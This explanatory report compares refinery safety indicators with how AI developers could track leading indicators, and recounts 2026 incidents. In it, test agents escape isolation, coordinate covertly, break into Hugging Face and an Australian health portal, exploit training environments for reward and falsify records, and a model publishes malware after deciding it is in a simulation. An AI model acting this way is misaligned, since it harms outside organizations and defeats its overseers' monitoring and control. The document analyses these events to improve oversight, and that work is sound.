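The interviews that Chadwick-Jones describes suggest otherwise. Nearly all the energy company's employees thought the bonus had no tangible effect on safety. They did not understand how their work affected a company-wide figure, and said they would try to keep people safe regardless. In an earlier round of interviews, senior leaders from 26 of 27 companies in hazardous industries described harm from safety bonuses, mainly underreporting. About 85 percent of the oil and gas companies in that sample tied bonuses to safety results, compared with about 20 percent of those in aviation and nuclear power.

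The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. People don't reliably report whether money influences them, especially when safety is involved, so the employees' denials are weak evidence that the bonus had no effect. Their reports of hidden and reclassified incidents are more convincing because they describe events that people saw. But neither study measured how many incidents went unreported, or compared similar sites with and without a bonus. The research supports a warning about injury bonuses more firmly than it supports any particular replacement.

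Hopkins distinguishes measures that people can distort honestly from those that they can distort only by lying. A manager whose pay depends on how many people complete a training course can shorten the course and train twice as many with a clear conscience, but one whose pay depends on how often alarms fail has to falsify a record to get the same benefit. He therefore advises companies to be extremely careful about including activity measures in bonuses, and notes that the Baker Panel seemed unaware of the problem. If people fall behind on inspections, he would first find out why, because they may not have enough staff, and cutting their pay would only encourage them to rush.

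The distinction is less sharp than he suggests. A technician who frees a sticking valve just before its official test has not exactly lied, but the passed test does not show whether the valve would have opened an hour earlier.

Hopkins also wants companies to choose goals that each executive can control. A personnel manager can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that enough people work in jobs critical to safety. At one company he studied, the chief executive writes such goals into senior managers' agreements and judges the results on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all". Such a judgment is harder to manipulate than a number, but the person making it can be wrong. BP's refining executives were "very complimentary" about progress at Texas City shortly before the explosion.

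### Making figures harder to distort

One common proposal is to reward people for reporting problems instead of for having none. American regulators have pushed companies in this direction. SHRM's *Tying Safety Performance to Incentive Pay Can Backfire* explains that a federal rule that took effect at the end of 2016 forbids employers to discourage workers from reporting injuries, so a cash bonus for a month without injuries could violate it. The article's alternatives include rewards for reporting near misses and completing safety training.

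Rewarding workers for reporting hazards also distorts what they report. Chen, Gao and colleagues surveyed 219 people and interviewed 75 at a PetroChina oilfield unit in China, where workers filed many hazard reports while major risks persisted. They identified four types of employee, including the "Reward-Seeker", and blamed a uniform appraisal system based on metrics for creating perverse incentives. If a report about a loose handrail earns as much as one about a corroded gas pipe, a worker seeking rewards will look for loose handrails because they are easier to find.

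The reward does not have to be money. Houette and Mueller-Hirth interviewed 41 people at eight sites in three countries and found that many employees preferred recognition, care and training to the material awards their managers assumed they wanted. Prompt repairs may be the most convincing way to recognize a report. By the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only 33 percent of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations, and the Board concluded that this kind of response discourages reporting.

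A company can pair each measure of activity with a test of whether the work succeeded. Suppose two plants each have 100 corrective actions due. The first completes 90 on time, but a follow-up inspection finds that only 63 of them fixed the problem. The second completes 80, of which 76 fixed the problem. A bonus based on closure rates would favor the first plant, while one based on problems that stay fixed would favor the second and give nobody a reason to sign off on a bad repair.

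Someone whose pay does not depend on the result should do the second inspection. They don't have to check every action. If a plant has signed off on 200 actions and 20 of them were not done properly, an inspector who picks 30 at random has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The inspector must choose the sample after the plant has signed off, because otherwise staff could do only those 30 properly. Sampling takes little work and makes false sign-offs risky, but it cannot find a problem that nobody recorded.

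To find unreported incidents, a company needs a record that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the tower levels that Texas City's computers stored during startups. An engineer could have compared those readings with the incident reports to see how much had gone unreported. BP had a computer program meant to flag departures from safe limits, but the Board found that it was not fully working and did not capture high levels in the unit's distillation towers.

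## Which reassuring figures at an AI developer could mislead as BP's injury rate did?

A figure can mislead an AI developer as the injury rate misled BP if it is measured often, can be improved and is publicized, but has different causes from a catastrophe. Refusal rates, benchmark scores, counts of harm to users and a record free of disasters all fit at least part of this description.

### Refusal rates

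A *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines. Developers often include these rates in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. Developers can test a model on thousands of requests in a day and then train it on the ones it got wrong, so they can measure the rate often and improve it.

The refusal rate is also more relevant to catastrophe than the injury rate was. An AI system could contribute to a disaster by helping with an attack when asked, and the refusal rate measures how often it refuses such requests. But an accident can also begin with a harmless request. In June 2026, an experimental model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was asked to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble getting the information and broke into a government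 website, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The request contained nothing to refuse, so a model with a perfect refusal rate could have done the same.

An average can also hide worse performance on the most dangerous cases. Suppose a test set has 9,900 requests that could cause limited harm and 100 that could cause a catastrophe. One model wrongly answers 198 of the less harmful requests and two of the catastrophic ones, so its refusal rate is 98.0 percent. Its successor wrongly answers 99 of the less harmful requests and ten of the catastrophic ones. The refusal rate rises to 98.9 percent, although the most dangerous failures have increased fivefold. A developer can reveal the increase by reporting results for the 100 catastrophic requests separately.

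The rate applies only to the setup the developer tested. AI products usually have extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but developers remove these for some internal tests to find out what the model itself can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company during such a test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states, plausibly, that its product filters would have flagged the models' output as unsafe, but those filters were not running during the test.

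### Benchmark scores

After the July incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often models attack computer systems outside their assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This rate measures the danger much more directly than an injury rate does, but a large percentage improvement can still leave too many failures. The July attack involved about 700 *agents*, AI models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and one was enough to break into the Australian website.

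A benchmark becomes unreliable when a model can raise its score without doing the task. The July incident took place during ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for other ways to pass.

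Some agents also falsified the record of what they had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the report with one employee of Redwood Research. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully without the transcripts. Either way, a developer needs to know how a model achieved its score before treating it as evidence.

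### Harm to users, and a clean record

A developer can count harms to its users, such as leaked conversations, service outages and bad medical advice. This count is the closest equivalent to the recordable injury rate, because such harms are frequent, the company can reduce them, and many have mundane causes. OpenAI reports that the July incident, in which its agents broke into another company, did not affect its customers' data or its products, so the incident would not have raised a count of harms to users. The count is still useful for measuring how well the products work.

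The absence of a disaster is even weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not know until late July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during tests, although the earliest case dated from April. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, each one attempt by a model at one task, and found six in which this had happened, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

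Six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, affected a total of three organizations. That rate sounds excellent, but in four of the six runs the model obtained login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Spot checks would probably have missed all six runs. If Anthropic had examined 1,000 runs at random, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking at least one of the six, and it would have needed to examine about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. A small random sample works well when a tenth of a plant's repairs are bad, but a developer looking for failures this rare has to examine a large part of its records. Automated review makes that possible, and Anthropic used it to find all three incidents within two days of starting to look.

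### Three sets of incidents in 2026

The table shows how long the developers took to find these incidents and disclose them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister |
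| Anthropic models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, reaching two of the three | July 30 |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

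Warnings had been appearing since the spring. According to OpenAI, agents were leaving messages for one another by May 12 and had gained unauthorized access to the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed examples of both around that time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

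On July 4, the agents' activity took down a shared internal service. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had identified, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI, like BP at Texas City, had the information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board in early July and did not understand why the agents' communication mattered. Staff also finished the repair within two days, which would have looked good in a closure rate, but the repair did not keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning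 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasizes. The company does not explain why staff let the June test continue, so there is no public evidence that deadlines or costs influenced that decision as they did decisions at BP.

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It has since restricted internet access from its research systems, strengthened the isolation of risky tests and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule may matter more than the extra monitoring, because on June 27 the security tool worked but people decided to carry on.

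OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. The system's performance on unfamiliar behavior would be better evidence.

#### The Medicare portal

The Australian break-in happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI found it only in the review that followed that attack. The model had gained access to public and non-public files on a portal that holds aggregate statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read any patient's records. The review also identified activity involving three other Australian government organizations.

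Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government documents, released in November, that show the delays most clearly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

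The Australian government was slow too. Its systems had not detected the break-in, its staff did not see the email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A September 18 briefing for ministers rated the impact low and repeated OpenAI's assurance that it had no evidence of access to credentials. Ten days later, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the model had accessed credentials. An early severity rating may rest on incomplete facts, and companies should revise it as they learn more.

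If OpenAI had noticed the break-in at the time, it would have had a serious warning about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Precursor events can help prevent an accident only if the company finds them before the accident happens. In this case, investigators found the break-in because of the larger attack.

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company now notifies those affected immediately and is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, new real-time monitoring had also let OpenAI report another break-in to the state government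 of New South Wales within 48 hours. That is far better than 29 days, but it is only one case, from a time when the company was under intense political scrutiny.

#### Anthropic and three organizations

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. In one incident, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

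Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner, including validating the internet connections before the tests, monitoring the tests as they ran, and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. It mentions no earlier warning. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes one earlier operational lapse at the company, in which a misconfigured system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March. The article was written before anyone knew about the break-ins, and the files were on a different kind of system, so the lapse is at most a weak sign of a wider problem with configuration.

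Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on outside providers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions organizational changes and a temporary halt in training.

### Did any routine figure get worse beforehand?

The public record does not show which of an AI developer's reassuring figures could mislead as BP's injury rate did. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Anthropic's account of its incidents includes a figure that the company had tracked regularly before the incidents. The Texas City refinery had been counting releases, so investigators could show that they rose before the explosion.

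The closest substitute is a reconstruction by OpenAI, which used automated reviews after the incident to measure how the main model's behavior had changed during parts of its training. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems had become more common. Unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, had risen sharply.

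The total amount of unauthorized communication closely parallels BP's injury rate. A manager who looked only at that total would have seen no change, because minor cases outnumbered the serious ones. But OpenAI calculated these figures afterwards. Before July, its monitoring of written reasoning had focused on models that its staff used for coding, rather than on training and tests.

The success rate on training tasks, which developers do follow, may even have improved because models exploited their environment. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI found cases in which models were rewarded after such exploits. In one case, a model was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have counted this as progress.

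The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, because the agreed scope of METR's independent investigation excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned remedies. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

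METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would have to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address its causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Where the comparison with a refinery fails

Engineers know in detail how an overfilled tower can cause an explosion, so they know which failures to count. There is no equally settled explanation of how an AI model comes to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. This is a reasonable explanation of one event, but it doesn't give the probability that the next model will do something similar. Without a better explanation, a developer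 cannot be sure which minor failures are precursors of a catastrophe.

The hazard also changes with each model. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest model recognized that its target was real and kept going, while the newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but cautions that three uncontrolled cases prove little. But models can carry old problems forward. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board in July after training during the period when an earlier one existed. A five-year average, which the American Petroleum Institute prefers for refineries, would combine several generations of models with different faults.

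Also, 92 refineries reported to API for 2025, but far fewer companies develop the most capable models, too few for researchers to repeat the survey of 63 nuclear sites. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". According to Axios, Meta later reported that its models had also broken into real systems during testing, but even three companies are too few for a correlation.

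A single developer, though, has much more data than a refinery does. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Developers can also repeat an incident under changed conditions, as OpenAI did when it tested whether different instructions would reduce attacks. A refinery cannot keep restarting a tower to see how often it overflows. The small number of companies makes it hard to compare organizations, but a developer can still study precursors among its own models.

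A more fundamental difficulty with testing is that a model may behave differently if it appears to be in a test. Refinery staff can similarly tidy up before an inspection, but an inspection does not change how a pressure gauge works. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model at first wrote in its reasoning that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the software. Good behavior in an obvious test may therefore reveal little about behavior elsewhere.

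A critic of the comparison could also point out that nobody died in these incidents, unlike at Texas City, and that the developers had removed safeguards to measure what their models could do. Both companies say that the safeguards on their released products would have blocked or flagged the behavior. On this view, the incidents resemble a failed pressure test more than a refinery fire, and treating them as evidence of decay could discourage companies from looking for problems and reporting them.

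But isolation was itself the safeguard for these tests, and it failed. Anthropic's assessment also supports the organizational comparison. The company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's *alignment*, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. People who study industrial accidents would recognize a company that relied on an unverified assumption about a contractor's equipment and did not read its own records closely enough. OpenAI's case fits the comparison less well because, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security.

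The comparison with refineries is therefore stronger for the organization than for the technology. AI developers cannot take a list of precursor events from refineries, because such a list depends on physical knowledge that has no equivalent for AI yet. But even without a theory of why models misbehave, a developer can measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can stop a test.

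## Which leading indicators could an AI developer track?

An AI developer could track how long known faults go unfixed, how many planted faults its monitors miss, and how often it breaks its own safety rules. The largest developers already collect much of this data. But they mostly publish targets, descriptions and one-time figures, which do not show whether safety is getting better or worse.

### Proposals from researchers

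*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and proposes two types of indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around them.

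The developer sets thresholds for risks and safeguards in pairs. In one fictional example, if a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. If it can't, it has to pause development. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to quantify how test scores relate to risk.

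Campos and colleagues' control indicators cover security against theft or escape, safeguards on the model's use, and evidence that a capable model will not cause harm. These measure the model and its defenses, not the organization. Before the attack on Hugging Face, they might have shown that OpenAI's isolation was weak, but not that warnings were failing to reach its leaders. In discussing culture, Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have incentives to pass on good news, so executives may receive only a small fraction of the information they need. But they don't suggest how to measure this.

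Other work on safety culture at AI companies has the same gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to check whether a company looks for hidden faults, not just whether it has safety policies. It describes a range of cultures from "pathological", where people blame and deny, to "generative", where they look for trouble before it causes harm. An auditor could place a company on that scale, but two auditors might well disagree, and a slow decline would be hard to notice.

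Questionnaire answers are easier to compare but contain even less information. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organization that campaigns on AI risk, companies chose from prepared answers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, answered that it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable but preferred not to publish the plan because its models were not yet that advanced. The company could give the same answer every year whether its safety work improved or got worse.

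### Figures that developers already publish

Anthropic has come closest to regular public reporting. Its safety policy commits it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic says these are "no hard commitments" but that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

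Because the goals have dates, anyone can check whether Anthropic met them on time. One goal was to find *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, 87 days early. The company judged this itself by comparing its automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September.

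In May, Anthropic also moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30, a delay of 138 days. It said it had shifted the resources to a broader set of security improvements that it expected to bring more benefit. That may have been a good decision, but a company that measures itself against revised dates can avoid ever recording a delay by moving each deadline before it passes. A fair on-time measure would keep the original date and list the reason for each change.

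Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing *training environments*, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. The problems included broken tasks and tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating.

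Companies rarely publish a failure rate like this for their own work. But the figure comes from one unusually thorough search, with no earlier or later value for comparison. If the next search flagged 5 percent, that could mean either better environments or a less thorough search.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models themselves. A company could devote that much computing power to monitoring without catching anything.

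The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that a model found a way onto the internet from an isolated environment in September. OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, much faster than the company's responses earlier in the year. The distribution of response times for all serious alerts would be stronger evidence than this one case, especially with a count of the breaches that the system missed.

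OpenAI has described its monitoring coverage in words rather than percentages, and the description keeps changing. In August, the company required monitoring for all training and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as a model called Sol. By the end of October, it monitored every training run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, all internal use of the coding agent Codex, and most work by some less capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described coverage of most deployments, including all internal ones that use tools. The coverage has probably grown, but without a percentage, outsiders can't tell by how much or what remains unmonitored.

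Companies also publish counts of activity. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outside *red teamers*, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested GPT-4o before its launch. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. These counts don't measure whether OpenAI acted on what the testers found.

### Indicators as evidence in a safety case

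A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that extend the idea to *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI added that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it listed them among its new processes. It now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release.

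A safety case depends on claims that indicators can test. Suppose a developer argues that it can safely train a model because its monitors would detect an attempt by the model to escape. If the monitors detect only 70 percent of the attempts that staff simulate, the developer has to strengthen them, rely more on other safeguards, or stop making the argument.

The guidelines also recommend two practices that would make indicators more reliable. One is to track whether models recognize that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. The other is to keep uneditable records of agents' actions, so that staff can later count incidents that no one reported at the time.

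### Four tiers for an AI developer

The scheme below is an illustration on the pattern of RP 754, not an existing standard.

| Tier | What it counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious unauthorized actions or security breaches | A model breaks into another organization's systems. An intruder steals a model. |
| 2 | Lesser unauthorized actions or breaches | A model reaches the internet from an isolated test but enters no outside system. A model takes control of an internal service. |
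| 3 | Safeguards triggered or found failing | A monitor blocks an escape attempt. Staff find a misconfigured test environment. A planted fault goes unnoticed. |
| 4 | Safety work done properly | Staff complete reviews and repairs on time. Monitoring covers the riskiest work. |

The break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three organizations in Anthropic's tests would be in Tier 1. The outage that OpenAI's agents caused on July 4, one week before the attack on Hugging Face, would be in Tier 2 as a warning.

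Refineries can sort releases by weight, but AI incidents have no comparable measure. A developer could instead sort them with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model entered a system that belonged to someone else, obtained passwords or other credentials, or continued after it had evidence that it was outside its task. The answers should describe the access a model gained rather than the harm that followed, which depends partly on luck. A model that breaks into a hospital's database and copies nothing has defeated the same safeguards as one that copies everything.

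A developer should also count incidents in the quarter when they happened, even if it discovers them later. A chart by date of discovery would show no incidents at OpenAI in June, because OpenAI did not find that month's Medicare break-in until August. The developer would have to revise past figures as it found more incidents, so managers should treat the most recent quarter's Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts as minimums.

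### Eleven possible indicators

The next table gives example indicators for Tiers 3 and 4. Staff turnover and survey results fit Tier 4 only loosely, because they measure the condition of the workforce more than any particular piece of work.

| Indicator and tier | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | What a bad value may mean | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews on time (4) | Safety reviews finished by the deadline | Reviews due that quarter | Review system | Reviewers have too much work | Approve without a close look |
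| Overdue actions at launch (4) | Corrective actions past their original due date on release day | All open corrective actions | Repair tracker and release log | The company releases models faster than it fixes faults | Move due dates or close unfinished work |
| Days from report to repair (4) | Total days from each report to a confirmed repair, or to today if the fault is still open | All faults reported | Reports and repair tests | Warnings do not reach people who can act | Leave out open faults |
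| Faults missed in drills (3) | Planted faults that neither staff nor monitors found | All planted faults | Drill team's sealed list | Monitors or reviewers have become less effective | Plant easy faults or warn staff |
| Policy exceptions (4) | Approved and accidental departures from the safety policy | Decisions and training runs that the policy covers | Approval records and searches of logs | Deadlines override rules, or the rules are unworkable | Rewrite the rule or stop searching |
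| Evaluation time before release (4) | Working days that testers had with the final model | Working days in the test plan | Access logs | Testing gives way to the release date | Shorten the plan |
| Monitoring coverage (4) | Hours of agent activity under live monitoring | All hours of agent activity | Computing records | Nobody is watching some risky work | Leave awkward work out of the total |
| Slow responses (3) | Serious alerts that no one with power to stop the work assessed within 30 minutes | All serious alerts | Alert and shutdown logs | Warnings stall on the way up | Label serious alerts as minor |
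| Wrongly dismissed warnings (3) | Dismissed warnings that a second reviewer finds valid | Dismissed warnings in a random sample | Independent second review | Reviewers are rushed or distrust the monitors | Choose a lenient second reviewer |
| Safety staff turnover (4) | Safety staff who left or moved to other work in the past year | Average number of safety staff | Personnel records | The company is losing expertise or its staff's confidence | Relabel jobs |
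| Anonymous survey (4) | Respondents who say they could stop unsafe work | All respondents | Outside survey firm | Staff expect to suffer for speaking up | Press staff for favorable answers |

#### Repair times

A developer that averages repair times only for the faults it has fixed can look efficient because it has left the hardest ones open. Suppose staff report ten faults. They fix six in five days each, and the other four are still open after 60 days. The average is five days for the completed repairs, but 27 days if the open faults are included, and that second figure rises every day they stay open. A fault should count as open until someone has tested the repair, since OpenAI's quick fixes in early July did not keep its agents off the internet.

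#### Drills

In a drill, a small team secretly plants faults that other people and systems should find. The team might disable a monitor, add a training task that a model can pass by cheating, or simulate an agent that copies credentials. The result shows how often the safeguards fail when tested, which is closer to an accident than a count of completed reviews is.

Developers already do similar work. OpenAI continuously has its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries and contact agents it has isolated them from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on tests of the company's own monitoring.

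A company could even hide an intentionally misaligned model among ordinary ones and measure how often its assessors pick it out. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's Roadmap includes a plan to use intentionally misaligned models to check the company's methods for assessing alignment.

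#### Exceptions and dismissed warnings

AI companies' safety policies usually state when to run evaluations and when to halt development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company could count how often it departs from each of these commitments. But a log of approved exceptions would miss accidental departures, which may be more common.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally broken their internal rule against rewarding or penalizing a model for its written reasoning. The rule exists because such training might teach the model to hide what it intends. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused the problem in a fraction of its training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a similar failure in the training of some recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed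 with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

As with near-miss reports, a higher count of exceptions may only mean that the company is looking harder. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the August report, lists several process failures that the August report disclosed, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. It would help to report how each exception was found and how long it had lasted by then.

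Automated checks also depend on the people who read the results. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which left the environments in training for longer. If reviewers dismiss 90 out of 100 warnings, the monitor may be inaccurate or the reviewers may be careless. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision can help tell which.

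#### Evaluation time

A shorter evaluation is not necessarily worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on preparedness, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks. But a company under pressure to release a model could give the same explanation, and the number of days would not show whether automation or that pressure had shortened the review.

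More days of testing would also not help if the tests covered the wrong problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access while it built new tests. A developer should therefore track evaluation time alongside the number of serious problems it finds only after testing ends. If testing time halves and that number stays low, the claim about automation becomes more convincing.

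#### Staff and surveys

Turnover is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. In a team of 40 that loses four people in an average year, chance could easily raise the number to six. People also leave for better pay or to start companies. Temporary transfers can distort the rate too. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. If a company with 100 safety staff loses 20 of them, its turnover is 20 percent, but counting 150 temporary colleagues in the denominator would make it appear to be 8 percent.

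A developer should report the response rate with its survey results, because scores can rise when unhappy staff stop answering. Suppose 160 of 200 safety staff answer a survey, and 80 percent say they could stop unsafe work. If only 100 answer the next survey and 90 percent say so, the score has improved, but the number of people who said they could stop unsafe work has fallen from 128 to 90. Bergman and colleagues found that survey scores lost their predictive power within months, so a developer whose models and teams change quickly should probably ask a few questions every quarter instead of many once a year.

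### Two quarters at an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer reports the following figures to its board.

| Indicator | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reviews on time | 97 of 100 (97%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Planted faults detected in drills | 44 of 50 (88%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Overdue corrective actions | 8 of 80 open (10%) | 24 of 120 open (20%) |

In the first row, twice as many reviews came due, and the share that staff finished on time rose by one percentage point. That rise is only about half the change that chance typically produces, so it is not evidence of improvement, even though a busy executive would welcome it as good news.

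The fall in drill detection is harder to dismiss. If the true rate was the same in both quarters, the best estimate of it is 79 out of 100, or 0.79. The *standard error*, the typical size of a chance difference between the two quarters, is then

√(0.79 × 0.21 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.081

The observed difference is 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18, or about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time by this approximation, or about 5 percent by an exact calculation, so the decline is probably real. Missed faults have risen from 6 to 15.

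The overdue actions support the same conclusion, since their number has tripled and their share of all open actions has doubled. These delays may not be independent, because one absent engineer can hold up several repairs, but they don't depend on how difficult the drills were.

A heavier workload for reviewers could explain all three rows. If the company still has ten reviewers, each now has 20 reviews in the quarter instead of 10. With 65 working days, that leaves a little over three days per review instead of six and a half. Reviewers can meet their deadlines by checking less, but they will then miss more planted faults. They will also have less time to follow up on repairs. The on-time rate measures when a reviewer signed the form, so it can stay high or even rise as the reviews get worse.

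The managers should first find out whether the second set of drills was harder. They can rerun the automated monitors on the first quarter's faults, but human reviewers may remember those faults, so they need new ones of similar difficulty. The managers should also read through the 15 misses. If ten involve the same monitor, the remedy is different than if ten came from tired reviewers.

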